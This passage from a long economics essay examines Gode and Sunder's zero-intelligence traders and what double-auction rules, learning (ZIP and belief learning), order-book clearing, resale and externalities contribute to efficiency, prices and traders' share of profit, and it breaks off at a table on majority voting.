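They also point out that the same restriction can often be read either way. A price ceiling can be described as the market rejecting bids above it or as traders submitting only valid bids. Both descriptions work because everyone can see the ceiling, whereas only the buyer can tell whether her bid exceeds her value. In 1997, Gode and Sunder attributed efficiency to "externally observable rules", and the no-loss condition is not a rule by that standard. It also isn't a rule under Smith's division, in which an institution works on the messages traders send and their values belong to the environment.

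The condition may also be more demanding than it looks in a laboratory, where the trader only has to compare a price with a number someone has given her. Outside the laboratory, she has to work out that number herself. Tubaro takes an example from Dupuit, in which the amount of meat a family buys as its price rises depends on what else the family could eat. If the price of other food changes, the most the family should pay for meat changes too. A program with a fixed value never has to make that calculation.

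The second premise therefore fails as Gode and Sunder stated it in 1993. Their traders needed some intelligence, if only the ability to know a value and stay within it. The claim that they needed far less intelligence than maximisation requires still stands, because they had no memory or strategy and knew nothing about one another. Sunder now writes more cautiously that "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient" for efficiency. The evidence supports that for random traders in a double auction.

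### One spending limit in three places

The dispute is partly about where a trader ends and the market begins. Suppose the buyer with a value of 8 is a company that uses a program to bid on its behalf. There are three ways to keep the program from paying too much:

- The program knows the limit and draws its bids at random between 0 and 8.
- The program draws between 0 and 10, but the company's own software discards any bid above 8 and makes the program draw again.
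- The company registers its limit with the exchange, which discards bids above 8 and makes the program draw again.

In all three cases, the bids that reach the other traders are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. This depends on the software discarding bids above 8. If it lowered them to 8 instead, a fifth of all bids would be exactly 8. Gode and Sunder tried both methods with a price ceiling in 2003, and the average price was higher when they lowered the bids.

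Although the market looks the same in all three cases, the credit belongs in different places. One way to see this is to change one part at a time:

| Where the limit is | After a switch to a program that ignores it | After a move to an exchange without such checks |
|---|---|---|
| In the program | The limit disappears | The limit still works |
| In the company's software | The limit still works | The limit still works |
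| At the exchange | The limit disappears only if the exchange stops checking | The limit disappears |

The company's software can be seen as part of the trader or as a rule imposed on it. The exchange sees the program and the software together as one careful trader, while the company sees the program as a careless trader working under a good internal rule. Neither description is wrong, so anyone who claims that rules have replaced intelligence has to specify whose rules they mean. The same ambiguity arises when a developer can either tell a language-model agent its limit or block any bid that exceeds it.

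At the exchange, the limit is a market rule, because the company has sent the number as a message. But the exchange cannot check whether 8 is right. If the company registers 12 by mistake, the exchange will enforce 12 just as reliably. In all three cases, somebody at the company had to work out what the good was worth.

The 1993 experiment fits either the first description or the third. Sunder remembers the limit as part of the trader's single line of code, but the published article attributes it to the market. Gode and Sunder programmed both the traders and the market, and moving the limit from one to the other would not have changed the results. More simulations of this kind therefore can't settle the second premise, which has to be judged by what a real exchange could know and enforce.

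### What the designers supplied

Rules also contain the intelligence of the people who made them. In a passage that Tubaro quotes from their 1997 paper, Gode and Sunder describe market rules as human thinking codified through a long series of refinements, and write that "if the trading rules are 'smart', the traders need not be". Some of that intelligence may not have come from a designer, since Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they helped the societies that used them.

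Some of this intelligence is general. The person who first gave priority to the highest bid needed to understand bargaining but not to know what any trader would pay, so the same rule works for tin and wheat. The experimenters had much more specific knowledge. Tubaro compares them to a central authority with perfect information, because they had assigned every value and cost themselves and could block any loss-making offer. No designer of a real market knows every trader's values and costs.

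Gode and Sunder also chose the range of prices. In their 2003 simulations, they capped asks at 93, twice the equilibrium price of 46.5, to make supply and demand symmetrical. They report that a higher cap raises prices slightly but has a negligible effect on efficiency, so this choice did not produce the high efficiency.

Finally, they made sure that the traders kept their promises, because the programs could not back out of a trade. People can back out, and Gode and Sunder noted in 1997 that rules mean something only if individuals follow them. An exchange therefore needs traders who will honour a bid they regret, or someone with the power to make them pay.

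## Which outcomes the rules secure: efficiency, prices and the division of profit

Allocative efficiency depends only on who trades, so a market can be 99 per cent efficient whatever prices traders pay. But people use prices as information, like the tin users in Hayek's example, and most traders care more about their own profit than about the total. The third premise, that efficiency is the outcome that matters, leaves out both concerns. Random traders do far worse on prices than on efficiency, which also worsens the division of profit.

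### When the average price comes out right

Gode and Sunder also claimed in 1993 that prices among the constrained programs converge to equilibrium, and credited the market's rules for this too. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) replied that the average price is predictable from the probabilities of the bids and asks, and that this average can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric.

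Cliff's lecture series *Market-Based Systems* (2008) explains how random trading can produce prices near equilibrium. A random seller's asks range from its cost up to the highest permitted price, and a random buyer's bids range from the lowest permitted price up to its value. Trades can happen only where these two ranges overlap. If the overlap is symmetric around the equilibrium price, the average price will be close to equilibrium, even though no trader aims for it.

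The costs and values of the six traders in the running example happen to be symmetric around a price of 6. The cost of 2 is as far below 6 as the value of 10 is above it, and the other four numbers pair up similarly. If prices can range from 0 to 12, the asks mirror the bids, so a trade at 7 is as likely as a trade at 5. The average price is therefore 6, in the middle of the equilibrium range.

If four sellers, each with a cost of 4, replace the three, the supply curve is flat because every unit is available at the same price. At any price above 4, all four want to sell but there are at most three buyers, so the equilibrium price is 4.

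Random traders cannot reach an average of 4. No seller asks for less than that, so every single trade would have to take place at exactly 4. We can work out how far off they are if a buyer and a seller meet at random and draw new offers until they agree. A bid and an ask that cross must both lie between 4 and the buyer's value. If either offer is equally likely to come first and set the price, the price is on average halfway between the two limits:

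| Buyer's value | Equilibrium price | Average price with random traders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.50 |

The three trades average 5.83, 46 per cent above equilibrium. An auction that gives priority to the lowest ask would probably lower this average somewhat, but not to 4. If the first buyer's value rose from 10 to 20, her average price would rise from 7 to 12, even though the equilibrium price would still be 4. Anyone who used these prices to estimate the cost of the good would be badly misled.

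Efficiency in the same market is 100 per cent if it stays open long enough. All three buyers get a unit, and it makes no difference which seller supplies it. Cliff and Bruten called the 1993 results "artefacts of their experimental regime". They have a good case on prices, and Cliff reports that simulated markets failed to reach equilibrium where the analysis predicted failure. However, the flat supply curve does not undermine the efficiency result.

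People can reach equilibrium when the supply curve is flat, as they did in Smith's Test 4 once he paid them real money, but random traders would be no closer to it in the hundredth period than in the first.

### A trader that adjusts its margin

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was the "zero-intelligence plus" trader, or ZIP, which adds a simple form of learning. Each trader has a limit price λ (the seller's cost or the buyer's value) and a profit margin μ. A seller asks for λ(1 + μ) and a buyer bids λ(1 − μ). For example, a seller with a cost of 4 and a margin of 75 per cent asks for 7.

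After every offer in the market, a seller compares the latest price with its own. It raises its margin if somebody has just traded at its own price or higher, since it could have asked for more. If it still has a unit to sell, it lowers its margin in either of two cases:

- Another seller has just accepted a bid at or below its own price.
- An ask at or below its own price has just found no buyer.

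Buyers follow the same rules in reverse. They bid less after a trade at or below their own price, and those who still want a unit bid more when their bids have been too low to get one. Traders who have finished trading for the period can still raise their margins, which affects their offers in the next period.

The size of the adjustment comes from the Widrow-Hoff rule, a standard method in machine learning that moves a number part of the way towards a target. The target, τ, is the latest price, q, with a small random change, so that it lies just above q for a trader who is raising its price and just below q for one who is lowering it. If the trader's current price is p, the calculation is:

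Δ = β(τ − p)

Γ = γ × (previous Γ) + (1 − γ) × Δ

new price = p + Γ

Here β is the learning rate and γ is the momentum, which determines how much of the previous adjustment carries over. Suppose the seller asking for 7 sees another seller accept a bid of 6. With a target of 5.90, a learning rate of 0.3, a momentum of 0.5 and no previous adjustment, Δ is −0.33 and Γ is −0.165, so the seller's next ask is about 6.84. If the same thing happens again, Γ is −0.22 and the ask falls to 6.61. Because of momentum, one odd price has little effect, but a series of them has a larger one.

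With the flat supply curve, this adds the competition that was missing. One of the four sellers is always left without a buyer. Unlike a random seller, which never reacts to a lost sale, this seller cuts its price towards 4 when its asks go unanswered, so it is likely to undercut the others in the next period.

A ZIP trader needs to remember only its margin and its last adjustment. It doesn't record past trades, try to predict what others will do, or calculate the best price. Cliff and Bruten describe this design as "a slight upward revision of the intelligence required", and they found that markets of ZIP traders behaved significantly more like markets of people than markets of random traders did.

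Some of the intelligence in ZIP markets came from their designer. A ZIP market has eight settings, which govern the traders' starting margins, learning rates, momentum and random changes (Cliff 2006, *ZIP60*). Cliff first chose their values by educated guesswork. He later found clearly better values with a genetic algorithm, a search program that repeatedly selects the best candidates and varies them.

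Learning that improves prices does not necessarily improve efficiency. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, learning slightly reduced efficiency when traders redrew their offers as in 1993, but raised it a great deal when they could not. In *Minimal Intelligence Agents in Double Auction Markets with Speculators*, prices among ZIP traders still converged to equilibrium when some participants were speculators, but efficiency fell as the number of speculators grew.

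### What counts as convergence

Prices can vary widely even when their average is correct. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a wheat exchange where the first buyer of the day pays $624, the next $371 and the third $736, and so on until the last pays $514, which is close to equilibrium. The next day is much the same. They argue that nobody would call this convergence, although it would satisfy Gode and Sunder's definition, under which the last trades of a period take place near equilibrium.

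Random prices tend to become less scattered within a period, because the most valuable trades usually happen early. If the last pair to trade is the buyer with a value of 8 and the seller with a cost of 7, they can only agree on a price between 7 and 8. When the next period starts, all the values and costs return, so prices are as scattered as before.

Gjerstad and Shachat measured the spread of prices by their standard deviation within each period, and compared three kinds of trader:

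| Traders | Periods | Median standard deviation of price |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained random programs | 150 simulated periods | 8.53 |
| People | Periods 6 to 15 of five sessions | 1.70 |
| Programs with belief learning | All 15 periods of ten simulations | 1.74 |

The figure for people leaves out their first five periods, when they were still getting used to the market. This makes them look a little better, but not enough to explain a fivefold difference, and the belief-learning programs did nearly as well with their early periods included.

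Belief learning takes more calculation than ZIP. A seller uses recent asks and bids, and whether other traders accepted them, to estimate the chance that a buyer would accept each possible ask. It multiplies that chance by the profit it would make from a sale at that price. For example, a seller with a cost of 4 might estimate the chance of a sale at 95 per cent if it asks for 5, 80 per cent at 6 and 20 per cent at 8. The expected profits are 0.95, 1.60 and 0.80, so of these three it chooses 6. It submits the ask after a random delay that depends on the expected profit and the time left in the period. Buyers do the same with their bids.

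Such a program tries to maximise profit, but only from its own rough estimates. Unlike a fully strategic trader, it does not work out how its offers will influence other traders. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that getting prices right takes more than avoiding losses but far less than full strategic rationality. The evidence from ZIP traders suggests that traders need not even maximise profit, at least for the average price to be right.

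### Who gets the profit

Scattered prices also affect how traders share the surplus. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) introduced a measure of this called traders' protection. A trader's competitive share is the profit he would make by trading at the equilibrium price, and traders' protection is the fraction of the total competitive share that traders obtain. A trader who gets a better price than equilibrium is counted as receiving only his full share, and the profits of extramarginal traders are excluded.

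Suppose that in the six-trader market the buyer with a value of 10 pays 9 to the seller with a cost of 2, and the buyer with a value of 8 pays 4.50 to the seller with a cost of 4. With an equilibrium price of 6, the result is:

| Trader | Competitive share | Actual profit | Part that counts as protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Seller with cost 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Buyer with value 8 | 2 | 3.50 | 2 |
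| Seller with cost 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 7.50 |

The right people have traded, so efficiency is 100 per cent, but protection is only 63 per cent. One buyer has lost three quarters of what she would have earned in equilibrium.

For two intramarginal traders with a value of v and a cost of c, the protected profit from a trade at price p is the whole surplus minus the distance between p and the equilibrium price, p*:

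(v − c) − |p − p*|

So every unit by which a price misses equilibrium costs one unit of protection, in whichever direction it misses.

LiCalzi and colleagues simulated markets of 200 random traders under the 1993 rule that cancels all standing offers after each trade. Average efficiency was 91 per cent, but protection was 71 per cent. A rule that cancels fewer offers raised protection to at most 77 per cent.

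Some of the random traders' errors cancel out, and protection arguably treats these too harshly. If a buyer overpays by 1 today and underpays by 1 tomorrow, it counts her loss and ignores her gain. Other errors do not cancel out. When a buyer and a seller meet at random, their average price is halfway between his cost and her value, so a buyer with a value of 10 pays on average 1 more than a buyer with a value of 8 for the same seller's unit. With the flat supply curve, all the errors go against the buyers. They would earn the whole surplus of 11 in equilibrium but earn 5.50 on average with random traders, so protection is 50 per cent even though the market is 100 per cent efficient.

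Intelligence can therefore benefit a trader even if it doesn't increase the total profit. Cliff describes experiments at IBM in 2001 in which people traded against programs, including a version of ZIP. These experiments defined efficiency differently, as each trader's profit divided by the profit the trader would have made at the equilibrium price. The ZIP traders averaged 1.03 and the people 0.88, so ZIP earned slightly more than it would have at the equilibrium price and the people clearly less. The ZIP figure comes from only two experiments.

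Whether the third premise holds depends on whose market it is. A company that uses an internal auction to divide computing time among its departments may care only about efficiency, not about which department keeps the profit. Independent traders keep their own gains and losses, so even in a highly efficient market, scattered prices can make their results seem a matter of chance.

### Random orders and real share prices

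Nobody can measure efficiency or traders' protection directly on a stock exchange, because traders' values are private. But prices and orders are recorded, so researchers have tested whether random trading can account for them. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko did this with data from the London Stock Exchange in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (2003; journal version 2005).

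Their model has two kinds of order. A market order buys or sells at once at the best available price, while a limit order names a price and waits. Both arrive at random, and waiting orders disappear at random. Unlike Gode and Sunder's programs, these traders have no values or costs, so the model cannot say whether a trade is worthwhile. It predicts the spread, which is the gap between the lowest ask and the highest bid:

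average spread = (μ/α) × (0.28 + 1.86 × ε^(3/4)), where ε = σδ/μ

In this formula, μ is the rate at which market orders arrive, α is the density of new limit orders at each price, δ is the cancellation rate and σ is the order size. If twice as many limit orders arrive at each price and nothing else changes, the predicted spread halves.

Farmer and colleagues measured these rates for 11 shares over 434 trading days, with about six million orders and cancellations. The model's predictions explained 96 per cent of the variance in the shares' actual spreads and 76 per cent of the variance in how fast their prices drifted, which is closely related to volatility. They had built the model before looking at the data. They could adjust only the band of prices within which they counted limit orders, since real orders, unlike those in the model, cluster near the best price.

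This is impressive for a model without any strategy, even with only 11 shares. But the rates came from real traders, so they already reflected whatever judgement those traders used in deciding when to trade and how long to wait. Farmer and colleagues say that they have left the harder problem of explaining the orders themselves for later, and that intelligent agents are clearly essential for determining the level of prices. Their result supports the narrow claim that once the flow of orders is known, the rules of the auction largely determine the spread.

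The model reproduces short-term price movements less well. Its prices reverse direction too often, which would give a clever trader an easy profit that does not exist in the real market. Brandouy, Corelli, Veryzhenko and colleagues (2012), in *A re-examination of the “zero is enough” hypothesis*, make a broader criticism. They accept that random traders can reproduce stylised facts, which are general patterns in share prices such as the clustering of large movements, but find that the simulated prices usually move unrealistically within the day and do not match real prices numerically. To get closer, they had to restrict the traders so much that it was hard to call the traders random, and even then they could not reproduce real price series. They conclude that such simulations have no quantitative predictive power and are useless for financial engineering.

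Farmer and colleagues put measured rates into a model of random traders to predict averages that differ from share to share, while Brandouy and colleagues want random traders to produce realistic prices over time. *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data* (2015) later tested several random models on 54 combinations of share and exchange and found that they had substantial predictive power, especially for heavily traded shares. More complicated versions predicted no better than a simple one in which orders arrived at constant rates.

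## The trading rules and economic settings the result depends on

The fourth premise is that random traders would do as well under other rules and in other settings as they did in 1993, when fixed buyers and sellers traded a single good for money. Some changes hardly affect their results, while others halve the gains or turn them into losses.

### Clearing the order book

An exchange normally keeps unfilled offers in an order book until somebody accepts them. Gode and Sunder cancelled all unfilled offers after each trade, which they described as a way to simplify the software. LiCalzi and colleagues tested how much their result depended on this rule.

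The main simulations had 200 traders. Each was equally likely to be a buyer or a seller, and had a random value or cost between 0 and 1. The traders queued in random order, and each one who reached the front named a random price that would not lose them money. Under the clearing rule, every trade emptied the book, and everyone who had not yet traded joined a new queue to draw a new price. Without the rule, offers stayed in the book and each trader drew only one price per session. Either way, the session ended when the queue was empty.

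| Average of 500 runs | With clearing | Without clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 91.0% | 49.7% |
| Surplus lost through missed trades | 5.5% | 49.5% |
| Surplus lost through extramarginal trades | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Even the best run without clearing, at 68 per cent, was less efficient than the worst run with it, at 76 per cent.

Nearly all the difference comes from missed trades. Suppose the buyer with a value of 10 in the six-trader example draws a bid of 1, which is below every seller's cost. Without clearing, she cannot trade for the rest of the session, although any of the three sellers could have traded profitably with her. With clearing, she draws again after the next trade between two others. The lone buyer and seller discussed earlier agreed half the time on a single attempt and almost always within ten. The 1993 traders got extra attempts when the book was cleared, and also because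 the computer started a new round of offers whenever everyone had named a price and nobody had traded.

Clearing the order book makes displacement slightly worse. A low-value buyer normally has to outbid the best bid in the book, but when the book is empty, any bid becomes the best bid. The average gap between the best bid and the best ask was 0.33 with clearing and 0.15 without it, so extramarginal traders could trade more easily.

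A market can be efficient without clearing its book after every trade. LiCalzi and colleagues also tried clearing it after only some trades, chosen at random. With 200 traders, average efficiency was above 90 per cent as long as the probability of clearing was at least 0.7. With 1,000 traders, a probability of 0.2 was enough for 93 per cent. This matters because full clearing cancelled about 18 offers for every completed trade, which real traders would find hard to tolerate. LiCalzi and colleagues preferred a different partial rule, based on a price band around the best bid and ask, which was about as efficient and better on their other criteria.

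With only 40 traders, efficiency was 74 per cent even with full clearing. Gode and Sunder obtained 99 per cent with twelve traders, but their market kept restarting the queue until time ran out. Missed trades accounted for 24 of the roughly 26 percentage points lost in the 40-trader market, so a longer session would presumably have recovered most of the loss.

The clearing rule substitutes for a very simple piece of intelligence. A person whose bid attracts no seller can withdraw it and bid more, but programs that never revise an offer need the exchange to cancel it for them. This is fairly direct evidence for a trade-off between rules and intelligence. The simulations in *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* also support it, since learning helped a great deal only where traders could not redraw. "The double auction" is therefore too loose a description of the rules, because both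 of these markets fit it even though their efficiency differed by 41 percentage points.

### Values that never run out

Prices among random traders become less scattered within a period because the most valuable trades tend to happen early, and those traders then drop out. Economists call this sequence, from the most valuable trade to the least, the Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999; journal version 2002) argues that this path is the only reason prices among random traders seem to converge. In the paper's example, the first pair on the path can agree on any price from 30 to 140, but the sixth and last pair must settle between 55 and 65, close to the equilibrium range of 55 to 60.

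Brewer and colleagues designed a market without this squeeze. When a buyer used up a value of 140, for example, the computer immediately gave the same value to another buyer, and it recycled sellers' costs in the same way. Supply and demand therefore never shrank. The 16 students in each of three experiments knew that new values or costs could appear on their screens at any time, but they did not know that the computer was recycling them.

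The first experiment, with an equilibrium range of 55 to 60, began like this:

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Variance of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 to 100 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| People | 301 to 400 | 64.8 | 18.1 |
| People | 701 to 793 | 63.4 | 6.5 |
| Random programs | About 1.56 million | 78.3 | 675 |

When people traded, prices settled down, and they moved towards the new equilibrium after Brewer and colleagues changed the values without warning. When the random programs traded, prices were as scattered at the end as at the beginning. A random trader draws its prices from the same range every time, so they can narrow only if something else in the market changes. People must have been doing more than choosing prices at random, though the experiment does not show what.

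However, people did not quite reach the equilibrium. In the second experiment, Brewer and colleagues raised the six highest buyers' values and kept all other values and costs as they were at the start of the first. The equilibrium range stayed at 55 to 60, because those six buyers would have bought at such prices anyway. Yet the price settled at about 76, compared with 63 in the first experiment. Brewer and colleagues attribute the gap to how fast values circulate. If traders use some values more often than others, those values count for more in demand over an hour than in demand at any one moment. Predictions adjusted for this were closer to the prices among people, and also close to the average price among the random programs.

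In *Competitive equilibrium and the double auction*, Rasooly based a test on the same kind of change. Competitive equilibrium predicts that some increases in traders' values leave the price unchanged, and Rasooly ran human double auctions to check this. When values stayed the same throughout, prices could be far from equilibrium, but the effect was weaker when traders left without replacement. Rasooly concludes that the Marshallian path is crucial. This seems to contradict Brewer and colleagues, but their data are compatible with his, because in both sets of experiments people's prices could miss the predicted equilibrium when supply and demand were constantly renewed. People in the 1999 experiments did agree on roughly one price, which the random programs never did.

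Very simple learning may be enough to bring prices close to equilibrium. In *The effects of periodic and continuous market environments*, Chaggar, Noble and Cliff put 22 ZIP traders, which adjust a profit margin after each offer, into a market with the values and costs of Smith's first 1962 test. Average prices still settled around the $2.00 equilibrium when traders got their units back at staggered times. This was an easier test than Brewer and colleagues' because traders who had just bought or sold were out of the market for a while, so some of the squeeze remained.

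### Trading one good for another

In all these markets, each unit has a fixed value in money. But in a whole economy, what someone will pay for bread depends on how much bread and other goods they already have. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) tests random traders in an economy with two goods, X and Y, and no money. Each trader's wellbeing depends on how much of each good she has. She offers to exchange a small amount of one good for the other, at a rate chosen at random from those that would leave her no worse off.

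In the first of Gode and colleagues' four simulated economies, one group starts with 80 per cent of X and the other with 90 per cent of Y. We can calculate from the groups' assigned preferences that the first group would at first accept as little as 0.08 units of Y for a unit of X, while the second would give as much as 18. Any rate between these limits benefits both. As X changes hands, it becomes scarcer for the first group and more plentiful for the second, so the limits move closer together until they meet and trading stops.

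At that point nobody can gain without someone else losing, so the allocation is Pareto optimal. Such allocations make up the contract curve, and every simulation ended on it, apart from a small error due to the size of each trade. As in the single market, traders reached this outcome without trying to maximise anything.

The random traders did not usually end at the competitive equilibrium, which is only one point on the curve. In the first economy, the equilibrium rate is about 1.46 units of Y for a unit of X. The traders set the rate by randomly choosing the angle of a line on a graph of the two goods, and the average angle, halfway between the initial limits, corresponds to a rate of about 1.03. The first group therefore sold its early units of X for less Y than it would have received at the equilibrium rate. The rate rose later, but by then the group had given up some of what it would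 have had in equilibrium.

Gode and colleagues also had 28 people trade coloured chips by walking around a room and bargaining in pairs instead of using a double auction. Twenty-six ended up better off, one ended up the same and one ended up worse off. On average, one group reached 93 per cent of its equilibrium utility and the other reached 110 per cent. There was only one session, so the experiment provides little evidence about how experienced traders would do.

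*Learning competitive equilibrium* (Crockett, Spear and Sunder, 2008) added a rule for learning from one period to the next. At the end of a period, each trader uses the final exchange rate to compare the value of her goods with the value of those she started with. Suppose she began with 10 apples and 2 loaves and ended with 5 of each, and an apple now exchanges for one loaf. Her initial goods were worth 12 loaves and her final ones are worth 10, so she has subsidised the others by 2 loaves. In the next period everyone starts again with the same goods, and she insists on a smaller subsidy. Repeating this leads the economy to competitive equilibrium. An earlier version (Crockett, Spear and Sunder, 2003) allowed traders to veto an outcome in which they were subsidising others.

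Traders now need to remember, value their goods and hold out for better terms. People seem able to do this in a double auction. In *Price Dynamics in an Exchange Economy*, Gjerstad (2007) found that their prices and allocations converged sharply to competitive equilibrium when he repeated the same economy several times. Traders could realise all the gains from exchange just by avoiding losses, but they needed some learning to get a competitive share of those gains, much as they did in the single market.

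### Resale helps random traders and tempts people

Displacement lasts only because the experimenters ban resale. Otherwise, if the buyer with a value of 5 got a unit for 3, he could sell it for 6 to the buyer with a value of 8, and both would gain. When resale is allowed, random trading has a much stronger guarantee, from a 1975 theorem by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter. In LiCalzi and colleagues' version, an economy with unlimited retrading and no externalities (effects on people outside a trade) must converge to a Pareto optimal allocation.

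Resale can recover the surplus lost in Smith's pairing of equal cards, in which everyone trades but the total surplus is zero. If a seller's cost is what the unit is worth to him when he keeps it, and anyone can buy or sell again, the $0.75 buyer can sell his unit to the $3.25 seller, who no longer has one. More trades like this will move the 11 units to the people who value them most. The theorem does not specify how long this takes.

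When traders can change roles, the choice of trading rules may also matter less. LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2005), in *Simple Market Protocols for Efficient Risk Sharing*, compared four ways of trading shares for cash:

- an auction that collects everyone's orders and sets one price
- a continuous double auction
- a dealer who quotes prices and adjusts them after each trade
- a mixture of the last two.

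Their simple programs chose at random whether to buy or sell one share in each session. As long as there was enough cash and stock to trade, all four markets typically reached the efficient allocation, and differed mainly in how quickly and smoothly they did so. In *Efficient allocations in double auction markets*, Pennanen (2020) found a similar result with a more general model, in which repeated sealed-bid double auctions converge to a Pareto optimal allocation if traders don't bid strategically.

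Markets of human traders have often done worse with resale than without it. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, describe two earlier studies. Dickhaut and colleagues found that resale greatly increased the number of trades and lowered efficiency. Kotani and colleagues found too many trades, low efficiency and prices away from equilibrium in double auctions with resale, and better results in auctions that set a single price for everyone.

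In Sherstyuk and colleagues' own experiments, eight to twelve people received random numbers of units in each period and could both buy and sell. Everyone valued a first unit at 275, a second at 225 and so on down to 25 for a sixth. Average efficiency started between 65 and 85 per cent and improved with experience. But when there was little to gain from trading, periods with excessive trading tended to have negative efficiency, meaning the group ended up worse off than if nobody had traded. People who had little or nothing to gain at equilibrium prices did most of the reselling. In periods with large gains, the extra trading did no apparent harm.

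Speculation can destroy surplus, as a hypothetical trade with the same values shows. A trader with three units sells the third, worth 175 to her, for 190. The buyer already has five units and values a sixth at only 25, but he hopes to resell it for 210. If the period ends before he can resell it, total surplus has fallen by 150, the difference between what the unit was worth to her and what it is worth to him.

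This does not contradict the theorem, because the buyer broke the theorem's no-loss condition when he paid 190 for something worth 25 to him. A program that bids at random, but never above what the item is worth to it, would not have made the trade, because its bids don't take resale into account. Here a more sophisticated trader does worse for the group than a simpler one, because he acts on a forecast that may be wrong.

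Linked markets have the same weakness. In *Tracking the Invisible Hand*, Bosch-Domènech and Sunder (2000) extended the random-trader experiment to several connected markets, in which arbitrageurs buy in one market to sell in another. A double auction could still bring the whole economy to competitive equilibrium. When they let arbitrageurs make speculative trades, prices still converged but efficiency fell. An arbitrageur who buys without a buyer lined up may be left holding goods that nobody uses. In their 1996 working paper, they wrote that want and scarcity within a double auction "are sufficient" for equilibrium, but they changed this to "can be sufficient" in the published version.

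### Why avoiding losses adds up to a gain

Nearly all these results rely on a simple fact about private exchange. If a buyer with a value of v pays p to a seller with a cost of c, the total changes by:

(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

If neither trader makes a loss, both terms on the left are at least zero, so the total cannot fall. Nobody has to consider the group's interests, because the trade affects only the two people making it. Where there is no money to add up, as in the economy with two goods, by the same reasoning each trade leaves the two traders at least as well off and does not affect anyone else.

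Displacement means that the total rises by less than it could have, but it cannot turn an ordinary trade into a loss for the group. When the buyer with a value of 5 takes the cheapest unit, another buyer loses a good opportunity, but her money and goods are the same as before, and the trade still adds 3 to the total.

If the trade or action also harms other people, the change becomes v − c − h, where h is the total harm to everyone else. The no-loss constraint ensures that v − c is not negative, but it does not limit h.

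Consider a pasture, fishery or other commons with 11 users. Each time somebody takes from it, the taker gains 1 and each of the other ten loses 0.2. The no-loss constraint permits the act, because the taker is better off. The group as a whole changes by:

1 − (10 × 0.2) = −1

If all 11 take once, each gains 1 from their own act but loses a total of 2 from the other 10, so each ends up 1 worse off and the group loses 11.

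More rounds of random choice make matters worse here, because each round is another chance for a harmful act rather than for a worthwhile trade, as it would be in a double auction. Making users better at pursuing profit doesn't help either, because a user who maximises profit would take every time, while a random user might sometimes abstain.

Whether an act harms a group depends partly on the group's size. The same act adds 0.4 to the total if there are four users and makes no difference if there are six. If a community grew from four users to 11, the same behaviour that used to benefit it would harm it.

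A different rule can solve the problem. If every taker has to pay 2 into the group's shared fund, taking costs more than the 1 it brings in, and a user who only avoids losses will stop. Someone who would gain 3 will still pay the charge and take, and the group will be 1 better off. Even users who choose at random, but avoid losses, would then take only when the group gains. But the right charge depends on how much harm each act does and to how many people, so whoever sets it needs information that an auction designer doesn't.

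### The conditions for success

The fourth premise holds for a fairly wide range of private markets, provided that traders get repeated chances and do not speculate. It is false as a claim about rules and settings in general. How much has to be in place depends on what the market is supposed to achieve:

| Condition | What it is needed for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traders can make a new offer when the old one fails | High efficiency | Strong for random traders: LiCalzi and colleagues changed only this rule and efficiency fell from 91 to 50 per cent |
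| Traders leave after trading and nobody replaces them | Prices that narrow towards equilibrium | Strong for random traders in Brewer and colleagues' simulations; mixed for people, whose prices settled there but could be far from equilibrium in Rasooly's experiments |
| Traders learn from earlier periods | Competitive equilibrium in an economy with two goods | Gode and colleagues' random traders stopped near it, and Crockett and colleagues' learning rule leads to it |
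| Nobody buys above their own value in the hope of reselling | High efficiency where traders can resell or hold stock | Fairly good: simulations of linked markets and several experiments with people, though Sherstyuk and colleagues found harm only when the gains from trade were small |
| Nobody outside a trade bears a cost | Any assurance that no-loss choices benefit the group | Certain as arithmetic, and an explicit assumption of the 1975 theorem |

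## Voting, division of work and other organisational rules

A trader in an auction needs to know only what a good is worth to her, and each trade concerns only two people. Members of an organisation work together, for example to decide which loans to approve, and one person's mistake can spoil everyone else's work. Organisations therefore have rules about who does what, who checks it and how many people must agree. These rules may make up for their members' limits, much as an auction's rules make up for random bidding.

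Herbert Simon argued in his classic *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that nobody can consider every option and all its consequences, but an organisation narrows each person's decision until it is manageable. It sets the goal, supplies the relevant information and lays down a procedure for routine cases. A clerk who handles refunds, for example, may only have to check a receipt, a date and an amount. She can decide well without understanding the rest of the business, because other people have already decided what the refund policy should achieve.

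The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that rational-choice theory works best where circumstances leave people little choice. The theory explains behaviour by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their goals. A firm in a competitive market must keep its costs down or close, so economists can predict what it will do without knowing how its managers think. Shoppers are under no such pressure, and the theory predicts their behaviour less well. This is close to Alchian's point about surviving firms, and it suggests that a successful prediction may be better evidence about the market than about anyone's reasoning.

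In *Being There* (1997), the philosopher Andy Clark connected this argument with Gode and Sunder's experiment. People often think with the help of things outside their heads, as when they do long multiplication on paper. Clark read the random-trader result as evidence that institutions help in the same way, by producing part of the performance that economists had credited to traders' minds. That seems right, though the traders still had to supply their private values. Clark's reading leaves open how much the institution contributes, but we can calculate this for voting.

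### What a majority adds

Suppose a committee has to answer a yes-or-no question. Each of its n members is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. With three members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. Larger committees do better:

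| Members | Majority is right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each member is right 40% of the time |
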